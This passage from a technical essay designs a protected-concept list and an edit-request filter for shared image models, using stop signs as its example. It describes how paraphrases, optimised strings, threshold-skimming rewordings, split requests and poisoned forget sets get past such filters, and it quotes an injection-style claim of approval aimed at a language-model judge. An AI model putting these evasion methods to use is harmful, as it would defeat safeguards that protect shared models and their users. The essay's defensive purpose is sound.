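Edits also lower the scores of preserved concepts' synonyms, but they do not seem to affect synonyms more than names. UCE left the names with 30% of their original score and the synonyms with 33%, and with every other method the synonyms also kept at least as large a share as the names. Most of the gap between the name and synonym scores existed before any edit. A tester who compared a synonym's score after the edit with the name's score before it would blame the edit for a weakness of the original model. Each wording in an entry therefore needs its own score from the unedited model.

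Synonyms matter for requests because erasing a concept under one name also affects pictures made from its other names. Erasing "garbage truck", for example, removes most trash trucks as well. After edits that named only the original terms, the classifier's first guess missed the erased object in 79% to nearly 100% of the pictures made from synonyms, compared with 42% before any edit. Erasing a synonym probably removes the original concept too, so a request that mentions only a synonym can be as harmful as one that uses the name, though Bui and colleagues did not test this.

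### Descriptions and near neighbours

People can also refer to a concept without using any of its names. Xue and colleagues call a wording coreferring if it refers to the same concept, whether it is a synonym or a description. For Mickey Mouse, one example is "The first mouse character by Walt Disney". They contrast these wordings with retained concepts, which are close to the target but different from it, such as "cat" and "pig" when the target is "dog". An unrelated concept such as aeroplanes would be a poor test of an edit to dogs, because almost any edit would leave it unchanged.

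To build the CorefConcept dataset, Xue and colleagues had a language model write 15 coreferring terms and 15 retained terms for each of 50 concepts (20 objects, 15 fictional characters and 15 celebrities). The model also graded each term on a five-step scale of certainty, and an expert could correct the lists in further rounds of conversation. A provider could draft its own entries in much the same way.

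The list can't rely on the nearest embeddings to find a protected concept's subtypes, because other concepts may be closer. In CLIP's embedding space, "dog" is 0.419 from "cat" and 0.466 from "pig", but 0.533 from "service dog" and 0.539 from "guide dog".

Descriptions can also be poor test prompts. Xue and colleagues used an image-and-language model to judge whether pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion showed the right concept. For objects, coreferring terms worked as well as names. For celebrities, names produced the right picture in 91% of cases and coreferring terms in only 17% to 18%. For fictional characters, the figures were 88% and 30% to 37%. The image model often fails to link a description to the right person or character. An entry should still include descriptions, because a reviewer or a language model reading the request can identify whom they refer to. But if the image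 model couldn't draw a person from a description before an edit, the same failure afterward is little evidence that the edit caused it.

### Broader and narrower terms

Research on erasure often uses "synonym" loosely. Amara and colleagues, for instance, group "kitten" and "tabby" with "cat" as terms that should be erased together, and use "tiger" and "cheetah" to check for unintended damage. That grouping suits someone who wants to erase cats thoroughly, but it causes trouble in a protected list because a kitten is a kind of cat, not another name for it. If a provider protects "person" and lists every actor's name as a synonym, it will refuse any actor who asks to have her own likeness removed.

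Narrower terms therefore need their own field, which records whether each one may be removed. For example, the filter can allow a request to remove one brand of exit sign but must block a request to remove all illuminated exit signs. Removing many narrower terms can also damage the broad concept. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that Stable Diffusion gets visibly worse at drawing any person as more celebrities are erased. The entry for a broad concept should therefore include a count of the narrower ones already erased.

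Tu and colleagues organise many erasures by having a language model group related concepts under a common parent, such as jays, macaws and bald eagles under "bird". A provider could use the same two-level arrangement to fill in the entries on its list. Two levels are easy to check by hand, though some concepts have more than one sensible parent. For example, a radiation sign is both a warning sign and a symbol of nuclear power.

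Erasing a broad concept often leaves the narrower concepts it covers intact. Saha and colleagues found this for "outdoor", COCO's group for objects such as stop signs and fire hydrants. A filter shouldn't rely on this, though, because a request to remove road signs includes stop signs, and a more thorough unlearning method might remove them.

### Concepts that appear in the same pictures

An edit can also remove something merely because it often appears alongside the target. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* reports that some methods also erase "stars" when removing Van Gogh's style and "freshwater" when removing the tench, a fish. A thesaurus would not link either pair. According to the paper, existing word lists drawn from ImageNet, dictionaries or language models tend to be too generic or of limited quality.

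The paper's own method, ReCARE, starts from pictures of the target. CLIP picks the vocabulary tokens that fit each picture best, and the software keeps the most frequent ones. Some of these are too close to the target, such as "naked" for nudity, and others are irrelevant, such as "scarlett". To sort them, the software measures how much of each token's embedding e is independent of the target's embedding c, scaled to length one:

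r(e) = ‖e − (e·c)c‖

A small value means that the token mostly repeats the target. The software clusters the tokens, discards the clusters with the lowest and highest average values, and then prunes the remaining tokens individually. For the tench, the paper lists "freshwater", "sturgeon" and "male" among the results. "Male" is presumably there because many photographs of tench show a man holding the fish.

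To protect stop signs, a provider has to apply this method in reverse and look for other concepts whose pictures contain stop signs. American school buses carry a folding stop sign on the side, so a request to remove school buses could damage stop signs. Pictures of stop signs would only show what usually surrounds them, such as roads and poles. Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept often affects a second differently from how erasing the second affects the first, so the direction of the search matters. The provider could generate pictures of the things people most often ask to remove, search them for protected concepts, and record each match.

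### Pictures, test prompts and upkeep

Reference images show a reviewer, or an image classifier, what the concept should look like. They also help with requests that consist of example pictures instead of words. Test prompts show whether the model can still draw the concept. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that evaluations increasingly cover close neighbours, combinations of concepts, paraphrases and changes of style or context. An entry's prompts should cover these too, because a model may still draw a hazard sign on a plain background when it can no longer draw one on a bottle.

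If the unedited model draws a protected concept badly, the provider should test that concept after every edit, however unrelated the request looks. In another experiment, Bui and colleagues examined 25 concepts and found that the damage from an edit mostly stayed close to its target. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small structure that holds church bells), which were damaged whatever the researchers erased, including Taylor Swift. The unedited model had drawn these two recognisably in only about 60% to 80% of pictures, compared with nearly all for most of the others. A rare hazard symbol may well be drawn as unreliably and damaged as easily.

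The remaining fields are administrative. Each entry lists the permitted exceptions, so that a reviewer knows which requests may pass, and names the person who answers for the entry and settles disputes. It also records when somebody last checked the wordings and scores, which become outdated when the provider changes the model or the language changes.

### An entry for "stop sign"

The following entry is an invented example. A provider would add to the wordings and attach its own images and scores.

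| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Stop sign |
| Meaning | A road sign that orders drivers to halt and give way, usually a red octagon with a white border and a white word |
| Reason for protection | Road users depend on it, and children and learner drivers get to know it from pictures. Nobody has a claim to remove it from a shared model. |
| Synonyms | Halt sign, stop traffic sign, R1-1 (its code in the United States) |
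| Spellings | Stopsign, stop-sign, STOP sign, st0p sign |
| Translations | French "panneau stop" and "panneau d'arrêt", German "Stoppschild", Spanish "señal de stop" and "señal de alto", Portuguese "placa de pare" |
| Broader terms | Road sign, traffic sign, street furniture |
| Narrower terms | Stop sign on a school bus, a crossing guard's hand-held sign, Quebec's "ARRÊT" sign |
| Descriptions | The red octagon at a junction; the eight-sided sign that makes cars halt |
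| Look-alikes to check | Give-way sign, no-entry sign |
| Concepts that usually appear with it | Crossroads, school bus, suburban street, driving lesson |
| Different concepts that share its words | Bus stop, stop motion, sign language |
| Reference images | Twenty photographs from several countries, by day and night, including Japan's red triangular version |
| Test prompts | "A stop sign at a crossroads in snow"; "a watercolour of a child beside a stop sign"; "a school bus with its stop sign out"; "a stop sign next to a blue bench"; "a red octagonal road sign that tells drivers to halt" |
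| What counts as a pass | Correct shape and colours for the country, with a legible word |
| Score before editing | Share of 20 pictures per prompt that pass on the unedited model, recorded separately for each prompt |
| Permitted exceptions | Removal from a customer's private copy, such as a game studio's, if nobody else uses it; removal of a style of graffiti that often covers stop signs |
| Person responsible | A named member of the policy team, with a named deputy |
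| Date | Added 7 October 2026; next review after a year or at the next change of model |

The definition of a pass matters. For example, the test prompts of Saha and colleagues include "small green wooden stop sign". A model that draws one has followed the prompt correctly, but a green stop sign is useless as a warning. The prompts also include a blue bench, because colours can move from one object to another after an edit.

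An entry for a language model's safety behaviour would contain conversations instead of pictures. The test prompts would include harmful requests that the model should refuse and similar harmless ones that it should answer. The wordings would include common complaints, such as "preachy" or "too many disclaimers", since few customers will ask to remove safety behaviour by name. The studies of synonyms and co-occurrence all concern image models, so it is unknown how well such an entry would cover the possible wordings.

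### The argument against fixed lists

So far, people write the list in advance, perhaps with help from a language model. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026), in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, object to fixed banks of concepts for erasure, whether they come from people, language models or CLIP similarity, because none of these sources accounts for how a word affects the generated image. An edit based on such a bank can miss words that bring the erased concept back, and it can suppress harmless related concepts. For example, removing "garbage truck" may also suppress "tow truck".

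Their method, PARSE, draws its banks from the image model itself. For each token v in the vocabulary, the model predicts the noise in an unfinished picture z twice, once with a prompt such as "a photo of v" and once with an empty prompt. The difference is the push that the word gives to the picture:

Δε(v) = ε(z, v) − ε(z, ∅)

The software condenses these differences into one list of numbers per token, averaged over several random starts and denoising steps, and ranks the tokens by how closely their lists match the target's. It then checks stored pictures of the top candidates. When the target is "apple", it drops "fruit", because pictures of fruit don't consistently contain apples. The remaining tokens form the bank to erase, and the software treats the rest of the vocabulary as worth keeping. The method can also handle phrases such as "stop sign", because it processes each phrase as a whole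 prompt.

This is a good argument against guessing which concepts an edit will affect, but a weaker one against deciding in advance which concepts to protect. PARSE can find that "tow truck" and "ambulance" both behave like "garbage truck", but its calculation doesn't show that losing ambulances would be worse, so people have to make that judgement. PARSE also still uses CLIP to check the stored pictures.

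The source of the words makes a measurable difference, however. Bui and colleagues tested their AGE method, which searches a vocabulary for the best anchor, with several vocabularies. With ChatGPT's suggestions of terms related to each target, AGE often chose near-synonyms, such as "chapel" for "church", and the erased object was missing from the classifier's top five predictions in only 42% of pictures. With ImageNet's class names, it was missing in 93%. A language model asked for related terms may return too many near-synonyms, which are useful in the synonym field but not in the field for look-alikes.

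Even a good list can work better if its terms vary during training. Xue and colleagues trained one version of their method on a fixed set of terms and another on terms redrawn at each step. For objects, the fixed version preserved 72% of neighbouring concepts unseen in training, and the varied version preserved 80%. For fictional characters, however, the fixed version was slightly better at erasing unseen descriptions.

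People should choose the protected concepts, and software should use the model's behaviour to propose neighbouring concepts, repeating the search whenever the model changes. The person responsible for the entry can then accept or reject each proposal.

### How long the list should be

Leaving a concept off the list exposes it to any request that names it, but each added entry can also stop legitimate requests. If each entry wrongly stopped one legitimate request in a thousand, independently of the others, a filter with 50 entries would stop about 5% of legitimate requests, and one with 500 entries would stop about 39%. These numbers are invented, and real entries overlap, but a longer list would probably still stop more legitimate requests.

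A longer list also takes more time to test. With 500 entries, 20 prompts per entry and four pictures per prompt, the provider has to generate 40,000 pictures after each edit. At one second per picture, that takes about 11 hours on one graphics card. The provider could test the most vulnerable concepts after every edit and the others in rotation, but it would then find some damage late.

There is also a mathematical limit on how many concepts an edit can preserve exactly. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an embedding has 768 numbers. If an edit to one of the matrices W had to preserve the outputs of 768 independent embeddings exactly, the only solution would be W′ = W, and the edit would erase nothing. In practice, methods have to trade preservation against erasure with far fewer concepts. Xue and colleagues got their best balance with five coreferring terms and three retained terms at a time, and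 report that much larger numbers made the terms interfere with one another.

A small list can work as well as a large one if its concepts are chosen carefully. When Bui and colleagues erased 25 objects at once, a small vocabulary they wrote by hand preserved other objects as well as ImageNet's class names did. The right object was among the classifier's top five guesses in 92% of pictures, compared with 74% for a list of 3,000 common English words, although that list erased the targets more thoroughly. These vocabularies supplied anchors, so the result applies to protected lists only by analogy.

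It is therefore better to list few concepts and describe each one fully. Adding a translation of "stop sign" helps the filter catch requests it would otherwise miss and rarely blocks an innocent one, whereas adding a new concept brings a new set of related concepts, disputes and tests. The provider can use every wording to recognise requests but pass only a few to the editing software.

### What to publish

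A secret list makes it harder to find wordings that the provider forgot, but a determined person can send requests and see which ones the provider refuses. Secrecy prevents a religious minority from checking whether it is on the list, and hides any concept the provider has dropped.

If everything were published, an attacker could use the synonyms and descriptions to see exactly which wordings the list does not cover. Published test prompts would also lose much of their value, because an operator could tune an edit to pass them. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, their method left the target recognisable in 13% of cases for coreferring terms used in training, but in 26% for coreferring terms that were not. A test limited to the training terms would have shown only half the failure rate found with the other terms.

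The provider can publish the names of the protected concepts, the reasons for protecting them, the exceptions, and the date of every addition or removal. It can withhold the full wordings and test prompts from the public but show them to an outside auditor. To prove that nobody has changed the withheld material since the last audit, the provider can publish its cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the material does.

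## Building the filter on edit requests

The provider needs software that decides how to handle each edit request after comparing it with the protected list. The designs in this section come from systems that check whether prompts ask for forbidden pictures or that stop a language model from repeating certain facts. Their scores show which techniques work on reworded text, but they are poor predictors of how well an edit-request filter would perform because its task is different.

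Suppose a provider receives three requests to edit a shared image model: "remove stop signs", "remove red octagonal road signs" and "remove my own face". It should refuse both sign requests, which describe the same object, and grant the face request after checking who is asking. No one has run these requests through a working filter, so the outcomes below are what the design should produce.

A prompt filter usually starts with the checks that take the least compute, so that few prompts reach the rest. Edit requests are rare enough that each one can go through every stage, so later stages can correct earlier ones.

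### Cleaning up the text

The software first standardizes the request by converting capitals to lowercase, removing extra spaces and invisible characters, and replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "о" in "stop". This takes almost no computation and stops trivial spelling changes from defeating the next stage.

Cleaning can also destroy information. In *DiffGuard*, El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to flag sexual and violent prompts, and tested them with and without cleaning that includes deleting numbers and punctuation. On about 1,400 prompts from an earlier study, the medium-sized classifier wrongly flagged 24.5% of safe prompts with no cleaning and 4.5% when the researchers cleaned only the test prompts, but the share of unsafe prompts it missed rose from 3.2% to 6.1%. On 600 prompts built around an automated attack, false alarms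 fell from 52.2% to zero, but misses rose from 2.1% to 20.1%.

The same clean-up would turn "st0p sign" into "stp sign" and reduce R1-1, the American code for a stop sign, to "r". An edit-request filter should instead try likely substitutions, such as "o" for zero, and keep the original text for the later stages.

The software also has to identify what a request asks to remove. "Remove everything in the street except stop signs" names a protected concept in order to keep it. "Stop signs with our old logo from appearing" contains the words "stop signs", but "stop" is a verb and the request is about signs with a logo. A form with separate boxes for the concept to remove, its replacement and anything to keep avoids most of these problems. If customers write free text, a language model can fill in the boxes for them to confirm. The form should also prompt for a name when someone writes "my own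 face", because those words could refer to anybody.

### Matching words

Exact matching compares the cleaned target with every wording on the protected list. "Remove stop signs" matches once the software ignores the plural. The check takes a fraction of a second, and a reviewer can immediately see why it flagged the request.

Approximate matching also catches misspellings. A common version counts how many letters it must insert, delete or replace to turn one phrase into another. With a tolerance of one letter, "stop sgn" matches "stop sign", but so does "shop sign". A shopping centre's request to remove shop signs would then trigger the entry for stop signs. An approximate match should therefore lead to a closer check rather than a refusal.

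*GUARD*, which blocks forbidden words while a language model writes, is much stricter. It stores the forbidden phrases in a trie, a tree in which phrases with the same beginning share a branch, and compares them with the end of the unfinished reply after each new token. With the settings in the paper, any overlap rules out that continuation. A false match does little harm there because the model can choose another word. In an edit-request filter, the same rule would block requests to remove "bus stop", so the software should match whole wordings.

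"Red octagonal road signs" passes this stage unless that exact description is on the list. The request about the face should also pass, because the list protects groups of people, not this customer.

### Comparing embeddings

To catch unlisted wordings, the software can turn the target into an embedding and measure how close it is to the embeddings of the protected wordings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

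This assumes that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024) rely on the same assumption in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*. Their Embedding Sanitizer changes a prompt's embedding before the image model uses it, rather than refusing the prompt. They train it on pairs such as "a nude person" and "a dressed person", and expect it to handle "naked" as well because "naked" lies near "nude". The sanitizer also scores how much each token contributes to the harm. In "a person in a birthday suit", for example, "suit" gets a high score. Qiu and colleagues report that the sanitizer withstood attacks better than eleven other safeguards on five sets of prompts.

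An edit-request filter shouldn't quietly rewrite a request in this way, because the customer would believe the concept had been removed. The token scores would still help a human reviewer, who could see that the word "octagonal" made a request about road signs suspicious.

Closeness alone is a weak test. With CLIP's embeddings, a threshold loose enough to protect guide dogs from a request about dogs would also link dogs with cats. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) address this by training a small network to make the comparison. Their filter checks prompts, not edit requests, against a blacklist of harmful concepts.

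To train the network, Liu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt around each harmful concept, such as "a man gets murdered" for "murder", and then a harmless twin, "a man gets kissed". The network sits on top of the image model's own text encoder, which stays unchanged. For each concept, it gives more weight to the prompt's relevant tokens, so "murdered" counts for more than "a man gets". It learns to place the harmful prompt near its concept and the twin far away. If h꜀ is the embedding of concept c and hₚ꜀ is the prompt's embedding as weighted for that concept, the filter passes the prompt only if

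D(h꜀, hₚ꜀) ≥ γ for every concept c on the blacklist

where D is the cosine distance (a small value means close) and γ is the threshold.

The researchers trained the network on 578 concepts and tested it with a blacklist of 145 others. Half the test prompts were harmful, so guessing would score about 50%. The harmful prompts contained the blacklisted word, a synonym, or a string optimised to give the text encoder nearly the same embedding as the original prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each method classified correctly.

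| Method | Listed word | Synonym | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| CLIP embeddings compared directly | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| BERT embeddings compared directly | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model asked whether the prompt is unsafe, without a list | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Word matching did best with listed words but no better than guessing with synonyms, so there is good reason to combine it with another method. Direct comparisons of embeddings, which need no training, barely beat guessing on synonyms. They may do better on edit requests, where the target is often a short phrase rather than a whole scene, but a provider shouldn't count on it.

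The result for new concepts matters most here, because a provider will keep adding entries to its protected list. Latent Guard's design would let the provider do so without retraining the network. The harmless twins were also essential. When Liu and colleagues left them out of training, the probability that the filter ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one fell from 91% to 61% for synonyms of the new concepts. For edit requests, a suitable pair would be "remove stop signs" and "remove bus stops".

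Training the filter took about half an hour on one graphics card, and checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. But the filter depends heavily on how complete its blacklist is. On an outside set of prompts, its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 60.0% when the researchers used only half of the blacklist.

A network trained in this way should place "red octagonal road signs" close to "stop sign". It may also place "my own face" fairly close to a protected group such as women, which would count against a legitimate request. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity threshold is brittle for another reason, since an attacker can reword a prompt until its similarity falls just below the threshold. Its filter instead compares the prompt with the nearest harmful and harmless examples it retrieves. An edit-request filter could do the same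 with protected wordings and permitted requests. "Shop signs" might then be close to "stop signs" but closer still to "shop fronts" and "billboards". "My own face" would be closest to earlier requests from people about their own likeness.

### Which encoder to use

The provider can compute these embeddings with the image model's text encoder or with a separate language model. Liu and colleagues chose the image model's encoder, which has to process each prompt anyway. For edit requests, a better reason to use this encoder is that the editing software also uses it to represent the request. In a closed-form edit, the damage to another concept grows with the similarity between its embedding and that of the request. A high similarity is therefore a sign that the edit may damage that concept, even if no human would call the two phrases synonyms.

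Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence in *InGuard*. They trained small classifiers on embeddings from the text encoders of five current image models and compared them with two classifiers that use separate encoders. On 10,000 test prompts, the classifiers built on the image models' encoders graded sexual content correctly in 93.0% to 93.8% of cases, compared with 89.2% and 90.7% for the other two. They flagged 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, while the other two flagged 8.0% and 13.1%.

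The image model's encoder may have done better because of its size rather than because it belongs to the image model. The encoders in the test included language models with four to eight billion parameters, while the separate classifiers had 182 million and 282 million.

Older models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4 use CLIP, which often fails to link a description to the person or character it refers to. A provider with such a model should compute similarity with both the model's own encoder and a strong separate encoder, and either result can flag a request. The model's own encoder helps predict what the edit will damage, while the separate one is better at recognising that two phrases mean the same thing. If a newer model's text encoder is itself a large language model, one encoder may be enough, but the provider should test this with its own descriptions before dropping the other.

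One practical advantage of a separate encoder is that it stays the same when the provider changes its image model. If the filter uses the image model's own encoder, the provider has to recompute every embedding and choose the thresholds again. Wang and colleagues set different thresholds for each of their five models.

### Judging what the removal would take away

A trained classifier can learn patterns nobody wrote down, but it needs many examples. El Khader and colleagues assembled about 250,000 prompts, including image captions and descriptions of film scenes. No comparable collection of edit requests seems to exist, so a provider would have to generate one with a language model and check a sample by hand. The provider couldn't simply reuse a classifier for harmful prompts, because a request like "remove stop signs" contains nothing sexual, violent or hateful.

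The labels in existing data can even train a filter to allow requests it should block. Wang and colleagues want their filter to catch the cartoon character Doraemon but allow "a round blue robot animal without ears", which they count as a look-alike. That makes sense for blocking one company's character. But if stop signs are on a protected list, the filter should also catch "red octagonal road signs", because the phrase describes stop signs. A classifier trained on Wang and colleagues' labels might allow it, because it too describes something without naming it.

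Classifiers also do worse than Latent Guard with unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues trained one on Latent Guard's data and with its architecture, but without a list of concepts to compare prompts with. On two outside sets of prompts, the classifier was right 73.7% and 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.4% and 70.1% for Latent Guard.

*GUARD* classifies each prompt using a language model's internal signals, averaged over the prompt, and finds the nearest stored answer with a separate sentence encoder. The researchers tested the whole system on questions about fictional authors. With Llama 2, the score for the authors to be forgotten fell from 0.985 to 0.391, where 1 means that a reply repeats the original answer. A model that had never seen those authors scored 0.408. The score for the other authors stayed at 0.982, so the system seems not to have affected answers about them. Edit requests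 are probably harder to sort than questions about particular authors, because a request to remove "street furniture" may or may not include stop signs.

For edit requests, the search is the more useful part. The software can retrieve the protected entries nearest to the target and pass them to a language model, along with their definitions and permitted exceptions. The language model should then list what the image model could no longer draw if the removal worked completely, and identify anything on the list that is protected. This works better than asking whether the request is harmful, because "remove red octagonal road signs" sounds like a harmless preference. A capable language model should recognise a stop sign from its shape and colour, and should also recognise that "all traffic signs" includes stop signs.

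A smaller model can make a similar judgement through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another. El Khader and colleagues also used this method to sort prompts by topic without training on examples of each topic. An edit-request filter could use the model to check whether the statement "this would remove stop signs" follows from the request, then repeat the check for each protected concept.

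A language model is fast enough to filter edit requests. The seven-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' comparison took 0.383 seconds per prompt, which is slow for a busy image service but negligible for edit requests. The model dates from 2023, so its scores probably understate what current models can do.

The customer's explanation should go to the human reviewer, not the language model, because a persuasive story or a claim such as "the policy team has approved this" might influence the model's answer. The model should receive only the contents of the form, with an instruction to treat them as data.

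This stage misses damage that depends on the image model's weights, as with "remove nudity" or "pirate flags". The provider can allow such requests only provisionally, until it has seen what the edit does.

### Setting the thresholds

Each score needs a threshold, and a threshold that works on one set of requests can fail on another. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested Latent Guard at its default setting on 2,216 harmful prompts and 2,400 harmless ones. It caught 37% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. Its average accuracy across the two groups was about 67%, well below the 82% to 87% in the original test with new concepts. Liu and colleagues had chosen their threshold using data similar to their test prompts. The blacklist may also have covered the new prompts poorly, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

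A provider should therefore choose thresholds by testing the filter on edit requests written for its own list. For each entry, it needs requests that should trigger the filter and similar ones that should not, such as requests about look-alikes or other concepts that share the same words. It must keep the wording of these test requests out of the list during the test, because a listed phrase has a similarity of 1 to itself and would make the filter look perfect.

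The test requests should also reflect how customers write. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite their prompts in five English dialects. A classifier built on the same base model as the small version of DiffGuard wrongly flagged 44% of the harmless prompts in Chicano English, compared with 16% in standard American English. OpenAI's moderation service caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in Jamaican English. Random typing errors that moved the embeddings as far as the dialects did not have the same effect. An edit-request filter with the first classifier's fault would refuse legitimate removals more often for some groups of customers than for others.

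The costs of the possible mistakes determine where the thresholds should lie. Let p be the probability that a request would remove a protected concept, M the cost of a missed request, F the cost of a false refusal and H the cost of a human review. If the reviewer always decides correctly, the expected costs are:

- pM for allowing the request,
- (1 − p)F for refusing it,
- H for sending it to a human.

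Allowing a request has a lower expected loss than reviewing it when p is below H/M, and so does refusing it when p is above 1 − H/F. If a review has a loss of 1, a false refusal 20 and a missed request 1,000, the filter should allow requests with p below 0.1%, refuse those with p above 95% and send the rest to a human. These values are invented, but the wide middle range is realistic for any protected concept whose unlearning would do serious harm.

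The provider can convert similarity scores into probabilities by grouping its test requests by score and measuring what share of each group targets the protected concept. Without this step, a similarity of 0.95 can't be read as a 95% probability. El Khader and colleagues offer their topic-sorting model with two thresholds, 0.95 for ordinary use and 0.8 for critical applications. On the 600 attack prompts, the lower threshold raised the share of unsafe prompts caught from 96% to 98%, while the share of flagged prompts that were unsafe fell from 96% to 95%. Such a small increase in false alarms would be welcome for edit requests, but the result comes from one small test.

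Even a well-chosen threshold permits some damage, because a request just below it can still shift a protected concept.

### Allowing, refusing or asking a person

Wang and colleagues' filter blocks the worst prompts, lets harmless ones through and modifies the embeddings of those in between. A filter on edit requests should instead send intermediate requests to a human reviewer. The following rules are one way to combine the results of the stages.

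| What the stages found | Decision |
|---|---|
| The target matches a protected wording exactly, and the language model agrees that the concept would be lost | Refuse |
| Nothing matches exactly, but both the embeddings and the language model point clearly to the same protected concept | Refuse, and suggest the wording as an addition to the entry |
| The stages disagree, or a score falls in the middle range | Send to a human |
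| The request may fall under a written exception, or concerns a person's likeness | Send to a human |
| No stage finds a protected concept | Allow, subject to tests of the edited model |

Under these rules, the filter refuses "remove stop signs" because the words match and the language model also flags the request. It should also refuse "remove red octagonal road signs", even though the wording doesn't match. If only the language model flags that request, because the embeddings miss the description, it goes to a human, who can see what it means in a few seconds.

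The request "Remove my own face" also goes to a human reviewer, who checks the customer's identity and should then test whether the unedited model can draw her. If the model draws a stranger when given her name, there may be nothing to remove, and an edit would only risk damaging other faces. If it does draw her, the provider can allow the removal of her likeness while protecting any group she belongs to.

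Before it allows a request, the software should also check the record of earlier edits to the same copy of the model, in case a customer is trying to make it unlearn stop signs through a series of smaller requests.

Every refusal gives an attacker some information about where the filter's limits are. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by returning an altered picture instead of a refusal. A provider can't honestly return a fake edit, but it can keep the filter's scores private and watch for customers who send many variations of the same request.

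### Example pictures and uploaded weights

Some editing tools accept example pictures instead of words. The filter can compare the embeddings of these pictures with those of the reference images in each protected entry. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker makes a similar comparison, but it checks finished pictures for content to hide. According to El Khader and colleagues, it compares each picture with 17 stored concepts, each with its own threshold. All 17 relate to nudity, so violent pictures pass.

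A comparison of whole pictures can also miss a small object. El Khader and colleagues describe how a prompt for a naked woman gets past the safety checker more easily if it places her on a big screen in a busy New York street. Similarly, a stop sign in the corner of a photograph may hardly affect the embedding. The software should therefore crop each object and compare it separately.

It can also have an image-and-language model describe what all the pictures have in common, then send that description through the stages for text. Wang and colleagues used such a model to turn real photographs into prompts for their test set. If a customer asks to remove "crossroads" but every picture shows a stop sign, the mismatch is a reason for human review. For the request about the face, the reviewer has to check that the photographs show the customer's face and nobody else's.

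An uploaded weight change is harder to inspect, because the file may do something quite different from what its label claims. If it changes a cross-attention matrix W by an amount ΔW, the provider can adapt the prior-shift calculation for closed-form edits to the embedding p of each protected wording:

‖ΔWp‖ / ‖Wp‖

This ratio measures the shift relative to the original output, and can expose a file that is labeled as removing billboards but strongly affects stop signs. It can't detect damage from changes to other parts of the network. The only general check is to load the file into an isolated copy of the model and generate test pictures. This procedure is inferred from how closed-form edits work, and no one has tested it as a filter. A cautious provider could refuse uploaded weights for shared models and instead make its own edits from text descriptions.

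### Asking for a name and nothing else

For language models, a customer often has to supply a forget set, a collection of texts containing the information to be removed. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Anchors to Supervision* that this is risky for both the customer and the provider. The customer has to upload the information she wants to protect. She may also submit texts about other people, by mistake or on purpose, and the provider may then erase facts she had no right to remove. They cite earlier attacks that used harmless-looking texts to make a model worse at ordinary tasks or to make the forgetting reversible, and evidence that checking the submitted texts may not be enough to rule out such an attack.

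Under one proposal, the customer submits only a name, such as "Taylor Swift", with a short description if the name is ambiguous, and the provider works out what to remove. A reviewer can read such a request in a few seconds, and an auditor can later see exactly what the customer asked for.

Their system, called MAGE, begins by asking the language model about the named person N times. It extracts the people, works and events from the answers and gives each item v the score

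s(v) = (number of answers that mention v) / N

The software keeps items that appear more often than a threshold, because these are more likely to reflect something the model has memorised, while items that appear once may be noise. It then queries the model about each one in connection with the named person to build a network of linked facts. It follows links through this network, favouring the stronger ones, and has the model write questions and answers about what it finds. A question about who released "Blank Space" goes into the forget set. Questions about related people, such as Ed Sheeran, go into a separate set of facts to keep.

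This network could help filter edit requests, although Li and colleagues didn't design it for that. It shows what the model associates with a name before anyone changes the weights. If a request asks the model to forget a general, and the network links him directly to a massacre on the protected list, the provider can send the request to a human reviewer or add the massacre to the set of facts to keep. For a private person, the model's answers may have nothing in common, which suggests that it has learned little about her.

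The tests show that a name can be enough to make a model forget a target effectively, but that unlearning can also damage the model's knowledge of related subjects. On a benchmark of famous people, the model scored 0.678 on questions about the targets and 0.690 on questions about related subjects before unlearning. The table shows the scores after unlearning with two standard methods, using either MAGE's material or material that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia.

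| Unlearning method and material | Targets (lower is better) | Related subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, GPT-4 and Wikipedia | 0.596 | 0.638 |
| Gradient ascent, MAGE | 0.537 | 0.638 |
| Negative preference optimisation, GPT-4 and Wikipedia | 0.640 | 0.651 |
| Negative preference optimisation, MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 |

With gradient ascent, MAGE's material removed more about the targets and did no more harm to related subjects. With negative preference optimisation, it removed much more, but the edit went beyond the scope the provider had set. The model's score for related subjects fell by over 40%, and its score on a general-knowledge quiz dropped from 0.406 to 0.166.

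Requests by name are not yet the norm. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes a typical deletion request as one that specifies a set of data. The proposal also suits requests about people or creative works better than requests about behaviour, since a customer who finds an assistant too cautious has no name to submit. It offers little protection against proxy requests, because a proxy such as "pirate flag" is already short and easy to audit.

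For image models, where many requests already just name a concept, the main benefit is that the provider controls the scope. If a customer asks for the removal of "road signs", the provider can offer to remove street names and tourist signs while keeping the signs that drivers must obey. Before making the edit, the provider should tell the customer what it will leave in place and get their agreement.

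## How paraphrased requests get past the filter

A request to "remove red octagonal road signs" gets past word matching, but it could leave a shared model unable to generate stop signs. Some customers will innocently describe the signs in their own words, while others will paraphrase after the filter has rejected the plain name. The edit does the same damage in both cases, so the filter has to assess the wording regardless of motive.

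### Why a keyword covers only part of a concept

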